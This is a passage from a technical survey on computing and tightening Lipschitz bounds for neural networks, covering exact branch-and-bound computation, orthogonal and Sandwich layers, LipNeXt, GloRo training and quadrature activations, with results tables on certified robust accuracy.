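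LipBaB (Bhowmick et al., 2021) also computes Euclidean constants. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends it from ReLU to any continuous piecewise-linear activation, including max-pooling and MaxMin, which sorts units in pairs. The algorithm keeps a list of regions, each with an upper bound computed from intervals that contain the Jacobian's entries. It repeatedly takes the region with the largest upper bound and splits it where a unit switches between linear pieces. When the network is linear on a region, the algorithm computes the Jacobian's norm there exactly and can discard every region whose upper bound is lower. If the search stops early, the true constant still lies between the largest exact norm found and the largest remaining upper bound.

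Splittgerber applied ExLipBaB to small networks with 9 to 13 inputs, trained on tables of measurements. The constants below are Euclidean and global. We can use them to calculate exactly how loose the product bound is for these networks.

| Data | Hidden units | Activation | Product bound | Exact constant | Looseness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 16, 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 1.3 | 21 seconds |
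| Abalone | 16, 16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 4.49 | 2.3 | 6 minutes |
| Wine quality | 12, 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 3.4 | 37 seconds |
| Wine quality | 12, 12 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.79 | 1.4 | 2 seconds |
| Wine quality | 24, 24 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.23 | 1.4 | 6 minutes |
| Bike sharing | 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 2.9 | 11 hours |

The product bound is at most 3.4 times too large here, but these networks have only three or four linear layers. Two other runs had not finished when they were stopped, one on the wine network with 24 ReLUs per layer after 12 hours and one on a bike-sharing network with MaxMin after 24 hours.

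Exact constants also help check other methods. The LipSDP-Network program gave 1.30 for the smaller wine network with ReLU and 5,895 for the bike-sharing network. Both numbers are below the true constants, as expected from the error that Pauli and colleagues found in that program.

Restricting the region makes exact computation much faster. For the wine network with 24 MaxMin units per layer, Splittgerber let every input vary within a fixed distance of zero:

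| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 seconds |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 seconds |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 seconds |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 seconds |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 seconds |

The smallest region reduces the time by a factor of 74 but the constant by only 22%. This fits the factor of 1.13 that Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for their classifier. In both cases the network is not much flatter near the chosen point than elsewhere. A local method may therefore help mainly because fewer units are undecided, which makes a tight bound easier to compute.

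As of 2026, exact computation is limited to networks with a few dozen units, unless the region is very small. Splittgerber expects branch and bound will not scale beyond the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure.

### Training with local bounds

The methods above take a finished network, which may have few fixed neurons around a given image. Huang and colleagues instead train the network to have more of them. To compute their bound, they delete the rows and columns of constant neurons from the weight matrices and multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. They find these neurons with interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat for every training image.

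An ordinary ReLU is constant only when it is inactive. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each ReLU at a trainable maximum $\theta$, so that it is also constant when its input stays above $\theta$. If we cap the first unit in the example at 2, it outputs exactly 2 everywhere within distance 1 of $x = 0$. The margin falls from 3 to 2, but the local bound falls from 1 to 0, so the whole ball is certified. Huang and colleagues cap MaxMin similarly, with a maximum for the larger output and a minimum for the smaller one. They also add a loss term that encourages more units to stay constant.

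The main loss uses the target radius $\epsilon$ as the size of the ball. It adds $\sqrt2\,\epsilon L$ to the score of every wrong class, where $L$ is the local bound for that image, and then applies the usual cross-entropy. Training can lower this loss by increasing the margin or making more units constant near the training images.

After training, this method could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, certified robust accuracy was 54.3% with capped ReLU and 60.7% with capped MaxMin. Huang and colleagues report higher clean and certified accuracy than the best earlier Lipschitz-based methods, which relied wholly or partly on global bounds. The new activations and the extra loss term contribute to this gain, so not all of it comes from the local bound. The largest CPL network, which relies on a global bound, reached 64.4% certified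 robust accuracy at the same radius.

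## Layers built to keep the product bound tight

Designers can also avoid a loose product bound by building the network from layers that stretch every direction equally, which removes the misalignment that causes the looseness.

### When the product is exact

Suppose that every linear layer is a square orthogonal matrix $Q_k$, and that every activation layer has an orthogonal Jacobian $P_k(x)$. The network's Jacobian is then

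$$J(x) = Q_K\,P_{K-1}(x)\,Q_{K-1}\cdots P_1(x)\,Q_1.$$

The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, so $Q_K^\top$ and $Q_K$ cancel in the middle of $J^\top J$. Then $P_{K-1}^\top$ and $P_{K-1}$ cancel, and so on until $J^\top J = I$. The Jacobian is therefore orthogonal wherever it exists, and every small change to the input keeps its length. The Lipschitz constant is 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants.

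The MaxMin activation replaces each pair of numbers with the larger followed by the smaller. It meets the condition because it only reorders its inputs, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix except where the two numbers in a pair are equal.

A smooth activation with as many outputs as inputs and an orthogonal Jacobian everywhere preserves all distances, so it must be a rigid motion. The nonlinearity therefore has to come from kinks or extra outputs. Kuang and colleagues add outputs by replacing each number $x$ with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$. This preserves the length of small changes because $\sin^2x+\cos^2x = 1$, but it doubles the number of features.

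The certified radius can be too small even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. Suppose a two-class network outputs one score and predicts the class from its sign. The score $|x|+1$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At $x = 0$ the certified radius is 1, although no perturbation changes the prediction. Brau and colleagues show that if the score is smooth near the decision boundary and its gradient there has length exactly 1, the score equals the distance to the boundary, so the certified radius is exact there.

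### What ReLU, resizing and the classifier take away

ReLU erases any change that reaches only inactive units, so the product bound can be loose even when every layer is orthogonal. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ has $1 \times 1$ orthogonal weight matrices and a product bound of 1, but it is constant, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.

Reducing the number of features also erases some changes, but it doesn't loosen the bound by itself. If every linear layer has orthonormal rows, then $W_kW_k^\top = I$ and the same cancellation gives $JJ^\top = I$, so the Jacobian still has norm 1. The bound can become loose only if the network first widens and later narrows. In the earlier example, one layer maps $x$ to $(x,0)$ and the next keeps only the second coordinate. Most image classifiers widen and then narrow, turning three colour values per pixel into hundreds of channels and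 eventually reducing those to a few class scores.

The way a network downsamples also matters:

- An orthogonal convolution that skips positions has orthonormal rows, so it has norm 1.
- Max-pooling over patches that don't overlap passes on one value per patch, so its Jacobian also has orthonormal rows.
- Averaging over patches of 4 by 4 pixels has norm 1/4. If we count it as 1, the bound becomes four times too large, but multiplying the averages by 4 repairs this.
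- Rearranging each patch of 2 by 2 pixels into four channels erases nothing. The loss comes later, if the next layer reduces the number of channels.

The last linear layer, which computes the class scores, can loosen the bound unnecessarily. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally, so the margins stay the same, but the layer's norm can rise. Kuang and colleagues prevent this in their MNIST classifiers by having the network compute nine numbers, which a fixed matrix with orthonormal columns turns into ten digit scores that add up to zero.

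Another option, last-layer normalization, scales each class's weight vector to length 1. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) notes that the network's Lipschitz constant can then exceed the bound set for it. The certified radius must therefore use the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes being compared, instead of assuming that the whole layer has norm 1.

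### Formulas that produce orthogonal matrices

An ordinary gradient step on an orthogonal matrix usually makes it non-orthogonal. Many methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and convert it to an orthogonal one each time the network runs. Two of them start from $A = \theta-\theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric ($A^\top = -A$).

The Cayley transform is

$$Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

A skew-symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors and purely imaginary eigenvalues $i\mu$. The transform turns each eigenvalue into $(1-i\mu)/(1+i\mu)$, which has absolute value 1, so $Q$ is orthogonal. The inverse exists for every $\theta$, but computing it at every training step takes a lot of compute for large layers.

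If $A$ is skew-symmetric, so that $A^T = -A$, the matrix exponential $\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \cdots$ is orthogonal because its transpose, $\exp(-A)$, is its inverse. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use this series for convolutional layers by applying the same convolution repeatedly and adding up the terms. SOC has to truncate the series, so the result is not quite orthogonal. If $A$ generates a rotation of the plane by one radian, stopping after $A^2$ gives a matrix of norm 1.118, and stopping after $A^5$ gives 1.0009. A certificate has to account for this excess over 1. Brau and colleagues point out that SOC computes the series for every input, even after training, so more terms make predictions slower.

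Block reflectors (BRO) use a matrix $\theta$ with fewer columns than rows:

$$Q = I - 2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top.$$

This layer reverses every direction in the space spanned by the columns of $\theta$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Computing it requires inverting only the small matrix $\theta^\top\theta$. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees takes two such layers in a row. A convex potential layer (CPL) whose weight matrix has orthonormal columns applies the same reversal at inputs where all its units are active.

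For a circular convolution, the Cayley transform and BRO usually work on a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, and the layer is orthogonal if every matrix is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. According to Wang and Manchester, the Cayley transform needs one matrix inverse for each of $s(\lfloor s/2\rfloor+1)$ frequencies for an $s \times s$ image, or 544 inverses for a CIFAR-10 image at full resolution. The resulting filter is generally as large as the image, so the network still needs Fourier transforms after training.

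### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid these conversions by starting with orthogonal matrices and changing the optimizer so that they stay orthogonal. Let $X$ be a weight matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss. A small change from $X$ to $X(I+E)$ preserves orthogonality, to first order, only if $E$ is skew-symmetric. The optimizer therefore keeps the skew-symmetric part of $X^\top G$ and takes a step of size $\eta$ along the set of orthogonal matrices:

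$$S = \tfrac12\big(X^\top G - G^\top X\big), \qquad X \leftarrow X\exp(-\eta S).$$

The exponential has a much smaller argument here than in SOC because it represents one training step rather than the whole matrix. Hu and colleagues stop the series after the second power if the root of the sum of squared entries of $\eta S$ is below 0.05, and use more terms for larger steps. The shortened series stretches a vector by a factor of at most $1 + 2\times10^{-7}$, so 10,000 such steps would add at most about 0.2% to the norm.

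To keep these errors from accumulating further, they compute a singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ after each pass through the data and replace $X$ with $UV^\top$, the nearest orthogonal matrix. They also reduce noise by periodically returning to an earlier $X$ and applying half of the total change since then. Removing either measure lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 by less than one percentage point.

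On the same type of machine, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, a network of block reflectors with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Rounding to this format can change a number by up to 0.4%, so a strict certificate should use the norms of the final stored matrices instead of assuming that they are exactly orthogonal.

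### Why LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts

The update above works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution's small kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and moves information between neighbouring positions in a separate step with no trainable weights.

Many recent image classifiers use depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate filter to each channel. Hu and colleagues state that if such a filter wraps around the edges of the image, it preserves the length of every input only when it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. The convolution then only shifts the channel and possibly reverses its sign.

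The proof has a gap. It shows that the squares of the filter's entries must add up to 1 and the entries themselves must add up to 1 or $-1$, but the filter $(\frac23,\frac23,-\frac13)$ also meets both conditions. This filter preserves length on an image only three pixels wide, so the theorem is false without a condition on the image size.

The theorem is true if the image is at least $2k-1$ pixels wide and high for a $k$ by $k$ filter. A length-preserving convolution keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular, and two images that each have a single bright pixel, in different places, are perpendicular. The filter must therefore be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more nonzero entries, we could shift the copy so that its last nonzero entry, reading row by row, lands on the filter's first, and no other nonzero entries overlap. The product of those two entries is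 not zero, so the filter and its copy would not be perpendicular.

A LipNeXt block computes

$$z = \sigma\big(M R^\top \mathcal S(R(x+p)) + b\big).$$

The orthogonal matrices $R$ and $M$ mix the channels at each position, and $\mathcal S$ moves some channels by one pixel up, down, left or right. The trainable offset $p$ lets the network distinguish positions, which matters because the shifts wrap around the edges. Filling the edges with zeros instead would discard the values that move out of the image. By default, a quarter of the channels move. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this setting, 62.2% without shifts, and 79.0% when every channel moved.

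LipNeXt still uses convolution, because $R^\top\mathcal S R$ is an orthogonal convolution with a cross-shaped 3 by 3 filter. This convolution mixes channels, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. The design restricts the network to convolutions that can be trained by updating ordinary orthogonal matrices.

The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of the first three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slopes are all 1 or $-1$, so it preserves the length of small changes. If it took the absolute value of only half of the channels, it would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. For a pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, the rotated coordinates are their difference and their sum, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller number.

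All the blocks therefore meet the conditions for exactness. After the last block, a pooling layer computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions. Its Jacobian has orthonormal rows unless a channel is entirely zero, so the network from the first block to the scores has exactly the Lipschitz constant of its classifier layer. The constant from the image to the scores may be smaller, because the first layer widens the three colour channels to 1,024 or more, and changes to the image may not reach the directions to which the scores are most sensitive. Hu and colleagues do not report how loose the bound is for their trained networks.

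### AOL: rescaling the columns

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) require neither an inverse nor a special optimizer. From an unconstrained matrix $V$, they compute

$$W = V\,T^{-1/2}, \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j \big|V^\top V\big|_{ij},$$

where $T$ is diagonal. This divides each column of $V$ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values of its inner products with all the columns, including itself. By the Gershgorin argument used for SLL, $T-V^\top V$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\|W\|$ is at most 1. The main computation is the single matrix product $V^\top V$.

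If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular, each sum contains only the column's own squared length, so $W$ has orthonormal columns and the bound is exact. If they aren't perpendicular, whether the bound is exact depends on the signs of the inner products. For three unit columns in the plane at angles of $-60$, 0 and 60 degrees, the layer's true norm is 0.87, below the bound of 1.

But a layer with norm 1 isn't necessarily orthogonal. If a weight matrix has two unit columns 60 degrees apart, AOL rescales it to have singular values of 1 and 0.58. The bound for this layer alone is tight, but if the next layer shrinks the direction that this one preserves and preserves the other, the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of only 0.58, while the product of their bounds is 1.

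The name AOL reflects the expectation that training makes the columns nearly perpendicular. This is plausible because a loss that rewards large margins under a fixed Lipschitz bound penalizes unnecessary shrinkage. Wang and Manchester say that experiments have confirmed the expectation, and Hu and colleagues say the same for AOL, CPL and SLL, but neither paper gives the singular values. Wang and Manchester did find that each AOL layer in a small network reached at least 99.1% of its bound, but as the example with two columns shows, this only means that the largest singular value was close to 1.

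A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot have perpendicular columns in its weight matrix unless some columns are zero. This may explain why AOL did worse than principal component analysis in the autoencoders of Kuang and colleagues, where the first layer reduced 784 pixels to at most 128 numbers. The best linear projection has orthonormal rows, but AOL rescales columns and would usually shrink that projection.

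### Deriving the Sandwich layer from LipSDP

Orthogonal layers bound each matrix separately from the ReLU that follows it. Wang and Manchester instead build a layer from two matrices with a ReLU between them and choose the matrices so that LipSDP always certifies a bound of 1.

For a network $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b)$ and a bound of 1, we can rewrite the LipSDP condition as

$$2T - W_2^\top W_2 - T W_1W_1^\top T \succeq 0,$$

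where $T$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Write $T = \Psi^2$ for a positive diagonal matrix $\Psi$, and define $A$ and $B$ by

$$W_1 = \sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B, \qquad W_2 = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi.$$

Substituting these and multiplying by $\Psi^{-1}$ on both sides turns the condition into

$$2\,\big(I - AA^\top - BB^\top\big) \succeq 0.$$

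The left-hand side is zero if $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$, which means that the rows of the combined matrix $(A\;\,B)$ are orthonormal. A version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices produces such a pair from unconstrained parameters. The resulting Sandwich layer,

$$h(x) = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big),$$

is 1-Lipschitz for all values of its parameters, so an ordinary optimizer can train it without solving a semidefinite program. Like CPL and SLL, the layer cannot use MaxMin.

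The certificate is exact for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$ when $b_1 \neq b_2$. This function is a Sandwich layer with $\Psi = I$, $B = (1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $A = (1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$.

The certificate can also be loose. Suppose $A = \mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, $B = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and $\Psi = I$. The layer's two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of their norms is 2, while the layer's certified bound is 1. However, $B$ sends the input only to the second hidden unit and $A^\top$ uses only the first, so the output is constant and the layer's true Lipschitz constant is 0.

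When Sandwich layers follow one another, no activation separates the last matrix of one layer from the first matrix of the next. The two merge into

$$W_k = 2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1},$$

and the whole network becomes a plain ReLU network. Wang and Manchester prove that this construction, with suitable scaling at the input and output, produces exactly those networks for which LipSDP can certify a chosen bound. It therefore has the same weakness as LipSDP, which cannot use the biases.

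In a Sandwich network, the norms of the merged matrices can be well above 1, so multiplying them still gives a loose bound. But the product of the layers' certified constants stays at 1, because each constant accounts for two matrices and the ReLU between them.

### Measured looseness

Wang and Manchester measured how close four kinds of network come to their bounds by fitting a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1. The networks had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters each, with certified bounds of 1, 5 or 10. For a lower bound on each true constant, they searched for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The table shows the certified bound divided by this lower bound:

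| Layer type | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1.30 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Orthogonal | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| SLL | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Sandwich | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

The orthogonal networks' bounds were at most 55% too large, even though these networks weren't the ideal case. The default activation in the experiments was ReLU, and the networks widened from one input to 128 units before narrowing to one output.

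In the AOL network with a bound of 1, most of the gap came from the ReLUs and from misalignment between layers, unless the search missed a steeper place. The steepest slope found was 77% of the bound. If each of the nine linear layers reached 99.1% of its own bound and nothing else were lost, the network would reach at least 92%. At the larger bounds, the AOL networks fell further short of their bounds than the orthogonal networks did, which suggests that the AOL layers had not become fully orthogonal.

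For the Sandwich network with a certified bound of 1, the norms of the merged weight matrices multiply to 65.9. The search found a slope of 0.999, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between 0.999 and 1, and the ordinary product bound is about 66 times too large. The certified bound is tight because its certificate covers neighbouring matrices together.

A square wave is a favourable test because the best fit is as steep as the bound allows at each jump, and because a network with a single input has only one direction to preserve. An image classifier has thousands of input directions and may not use its full Lipschitz bound in any of them, so its ratios may not be as small.

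A tight certificate also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good network. In the MNIST comparison by Kuang and colleagues, Sandwich layers reached a lower training loss than AOL, CPL and SLL at every Lipschitz bound from 21.5 to 100. But in the autoencoders that compress each image to 128 numbers, Sandwich layers had a reconstruction error of 7.77, compared with 4.29 for principal component analysis. Sandwich layers can represent that linear projection if the biases keep every ReLU active, so the higher error must come from training. The error also depends on which length-preserving activation is used. In the same test, replacing MaxMin with FullSort, which sorts all the units in a layer instead of pairs, raised the error from 4.27 to 6.59.

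## Training a network to make its product bound tight

We can add the product bound to the training loss instead of restricting the layers. Training then favors weights that fit the data and keep the bound small. The bound can fall because the function becomes flatter, which lowers the true Lipschitz constant, or because the weights change to compute the same function with smaller norms, which brings the bound closer to the true constant.

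### What a penalty does in a linear network

The linear layers $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(a,1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1/a,1)$, with $a \ge 1$, together compute the identity for every $a$, so the training loss does not depend on $a$. But the product bound equals $a$. If we add a small multiple of this bound to the loss, gradient descent lowers $a$ to 1 without changing the function, and the bound then equals the true Lipschitz constant.

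This is an instance of the theorem, by Kuang and colleagues, that a linear network computing the identity has a tight product bound exactly when every layer has condition number 1. For the proof, suppose that square matrices satisfy $W_L\cdots W_1 = I$, and let $K$ be the product of their spectral norms. By the composition rule, $K$ is at least 1. If $K = 1$, then, since $W_{L-1}\cdots W_1$ is the inverse of $W_L$,

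$$\|W_L\|\,\|W_L^{-1}\| \le K = 1.$$

The left-hand side is the condition number of $W_L$, which is never below 1, so it must equal 1. Repeating the argument for the remaining layers shows that every matrix has condition number 1. Conversely, if every matrix has condition number 1, each is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. The norm of a product of such matrices equals the product of their norms, so $K = 1$.

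The theorem shows which weights minimize the product but does not prove that gradient descent finds them. The condition number has to be 1 only because the network computes the identity. For example, if one layer is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ and the next is the identity, the product bound is tight even though the first layer has condition number 2.

### Why the proof does not extend to nonlinear networks

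The proof relies on changing one linear layer and undoing the change in the next. With an activation function between the layers, the next layer can't undo most such changes, so a penalty has fewer ways to lower the product without changing the function the network computes.

Some remain. A penalty can still shrink the weights of dead neurons and balance badly scaled ReLU units.

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is harder, because rescaling its units cannot bring the product bound of 2 down to the true constant of 1. However, we can write the same function with a second hidden layer as

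$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)\big).$$

Every weight is now 1 or $-1$, so the product bound is 1. A larger network can therefore represent a function with a tight bound even when a smaller network's bound for the same function is loose, but training isn't guaranteed to find that version. A penalty might just make the function flatter. Kuang and colleagues claim only that when a network has more parameters than it needs, there may be a direction in which changing the weights lowers the product and hardly changes the function. They cite measurements on a type of network called GloRo as evidence.

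### GloRo: an extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the product bound into the network's output. Let $j$ be the class with the top score at an input $x$, and let $K_{ij}$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of classes $j$ and $i$. For a target radius $\epsilon$, a GloRo network adds one more class with the score

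$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i\ne j}\,\big\{f_i(x)+\epsilon K_{ij}\big\}.$$

If the highest score among the original classes exceeds $f_\bot(x)$, no other original class can score higher within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the network's output certifies the prediction. Otherwise the network outputs the extra class, which means it makes no prediction.

No training image has the extra class as its label, so ordinary cross-entropy gives a low loss only when the network classifies the image correctly and certifies it. For example, suppose the correct class scores 5, its only rival scores 3, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. With $K_{ij} = 10$, the extra class scores 8 and the loss is 3.06. With $K_{ij} = 2$, the extra class scores 4 and the loss is 0.41. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing a layer's norm, even if the original scores stay the same. Rescaling all the scores would not help, because it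 leaves the certified radius unchanged.

The loss in Lipschitz-margin training, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds $\sqrt2\,\epsilon L$ to the score of every wrong class. Leino and colleagues argue that using a single extra class avoids penalizing wrong classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image. They report certified robust accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, compared with 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training, although the two figures come from different architectures and training settings. The loss for their best networks combines ordinary cross-entropy with a separate term for the effect of the extra class, so the designer can choose how much weight to give robustness.

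Leino and colleagues run five rounds of power iteration per training step, and run it to convergence before certifying. A training pass through CIFAR-10 took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for standard training.

### How tight the GloRo bounds became

Leino and colleagues measured the bounds after training. To find a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, they started from 100 random pairs of test images and moved both images in each pair by gradient steps to maximize the change in a score difference per unit of distance between the images. The GloRo networks in the table have seven or eight linear layers and use the pair-sorting activation MaxMin. Certified robust accuracy is measured at radius 1.58 for MNIST and 0.14 for the other datasets.

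| Data | Training | Product bound | Largest slope found | Bound divided by slope | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 390 | 0% |
| MNIST | GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 12 million | 1,100 | 11,000 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 22 million | 360 | 61,000 | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 22.4% |

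On CIFAR-10, GloRo training reduced the largest slope found by a factor of 100 and the product bound by a factor of about 760,000. A flatter function can explain only a small part of the drop in the bound, unless the search missed much steeper slopes in the standard network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 85.7% to 77.0%, so the function did change.

The GloRo bounds are at most 2.1 times too large, and perhaps less, since the search gets harder as the images get larger. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the bound with the largest slope found would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%. This suggests that tightening the global bound further could gain at most about six points for this network, although certificates based on that slope would not be valid.

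MaxMin could explain some of the tightness, and so could the orthogonal weight matrices that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks started with. But training against the bound can produce a tight product without either, since a ReLU network trained on MNIST from ordinary random weights ended with a bound of 3.2 and a largest slope of 3.0. MaxMin still raised certified robust accuracy by 7 to 11 points across the three datasets.

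A GloRo network uses one global bound for every image, even where the function is flatter. Leino and colleagues found that the average local slope around test images was 35% of the product bound on MNIST and 6% on TinyImageNet. They also prove that, in principle, using a global bound need not limit certification. If local constants certify a finite set of images at radius $\epsilon$, images with different predictions must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. We can then define a new classifier whose score is the distance to the nearest boundary between differently labelled images, divided by $\epsilon$. Its global constant is at most $1/\epsilon$, and it certifies all of those images. The theorem does not show that training can find such a classifier, or that its product bound would be tight.

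### Training under a semidefinite constraint

Training can also use a tighter bound than the product. Pauli and colleagues, who corrected the error in LipSDP, use LipSDP's corrected bound in training as a penalty or a limit. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP's condition describes a convex set of weights if the multipliers are fixed, so the optimizer can alternate between reducing the training loss and solving a semidefinite program that keeps the weights close to, or inside, that set. This method exploits slope restriction but takes a lot of computation. If each program took the 28 seconds that LipSDP needed for 1,000 hidden units, solving 1,000 of them would take almost eight hours.

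### The quadrature activation

Kuang and colleagues keep the plain product bound and use the length-preserving pair of cosine and sine described earlier. Their quadrature activation also gives each hidden number $z$ its own scale $\lambda$:

$$z \mapsto \big(\lambda\cos(z/\lambda),\ \lambda\sin(z/\lambda)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is positive and trainable. This winds the number line around a circle of radius $\lambda$. The scale cancels in the derivative, $(-\sin(z/\lambda), \cos(z/\lambda))$, so small changes still keep their length and no unit can be dead. Larger distances can shrink, since two values of $z$ that differ by $2\pi\lambda$ produce the same pair.

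The next linear layer multiplies the cosines by a matrix $A$ and the sines by a matrix $B$. Its factor in the product bound is the spectral norm of the combined matrix $(A\;\,B)$.

This activation also makes biases unnecessary. With ordinary sine units, the function $\sin(x)+\sin(x+b)$ has a product bound of 2 for every bias $b$, while its true constant ranges from 2 at $b = 0$ to 0 at $b = \pi$. The addition formula for sines gives

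$$\sin(x)+\sin(x+b) = \sin(b)\cos(x)+\big(1+\cos(b)\big)\sin(x).$$

A single quadrature unit can compute the right-hand side with output weights $\sin(b)$ and $1+\cos(b)$. The norm of these weights is $2\,|\cos(b/2)|$, which equals the true constant for every $b$. The bias is now part of the weights, so it affects their spectral norm.

The scale $\lambda$ lets us move steepness between two layers without changing the function, which ReLU networks allow automatically. For example, we can write $\cos(10x)$ with an input weight of 10, a scale of 1 and an output weight of 1, or with an input weight of 1, a scale of 0.1 and an output weight of 10. Training can therefore divide the steepness in whatever way gives the smallest product.

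The product bound can still be loose. If two quadrature units both receive $x$ and the next layer subtracts one sine from the other, the function is zero but the product bound is 2. A penalty can remove this looseness, because shrinking both output weights together leaves the function at zero. Misalignment that depends on several layers may be harder to remove. Kuang and colleagues describe their analysis as semi-rigorous.

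### Steering the product to a target

To reach a chosen Lipschitz bound $L^*$, Kuang and colleagues minimize the training loss plus $\mu K$, where $K$ is the product bound. Every 200 steps they update the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{K}{L^*}\,\mu.$$

The multiplier $\mu$ doubles if the product is twice the target and halves if the product is half the target. It stops changing only when the product equals the target.

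The product moves above and below $L^*$ during training, so this method does not guarantee the bound in advance. Of the 20 MNIST classifiers trained this way, one finished above its target, at 77.60 instead of 77.43. Kuang and colleagues calculate each spectral norm by eigendecomposition, which avoids the underestimates of power iteration.

### Results on MNIST

Kuang and colleagues compared their method with layers that satisfy the bound by construction, and with a plain ReLU network trained with the same multiplier update. The table shows the training loss at five of the ten bounds.

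| Lipschitz bound | Quadrature | ReLU with the same training | Sandwich | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| 16.7 | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | $4.2\times10^{-5}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| 46.4 | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | $8.0\times10^{-7}$ | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ |
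| 100 | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |

The quadrature network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten bounds, and CPL did at the three smallest. The ReLU network's loss was 1.8 to 12 times that of the quadrature network, so the activation contributes to the result. But the ReLU network had a lower loss than Sandwich layers at the three largest bounds, using only the product bound, which researchers usually dismiss as too loose.

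These differences in loss have little practical effect here, since test accuracy was above 98% for every method and bound. For a well-classified image, cross-entropy is roughly $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the margin. At a bound of 100, the quadrature network's loss is 2.5 times smaller than that of Sandwich layers, so its margin is about 0.9 larger. This would add only about 0.006 to a certified radius of roughly 0.125. Kuang and colleagues report no certified robust accuracy.

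The advantage was larger for autoencoders with a Lipschitz bound of 1. For codes of 8 to 128 numbers, the quadrature network's reconstruction error was 12 to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis. None of the other methods improved on principal component analysis by more than about 0.5%. At a given code size, the quadrature network has more weights than the plain ReLU network, about 50% more in the largest case, because its output layer takes both a cosine and a sine from each hidden unit. Each result comes from a single training run.

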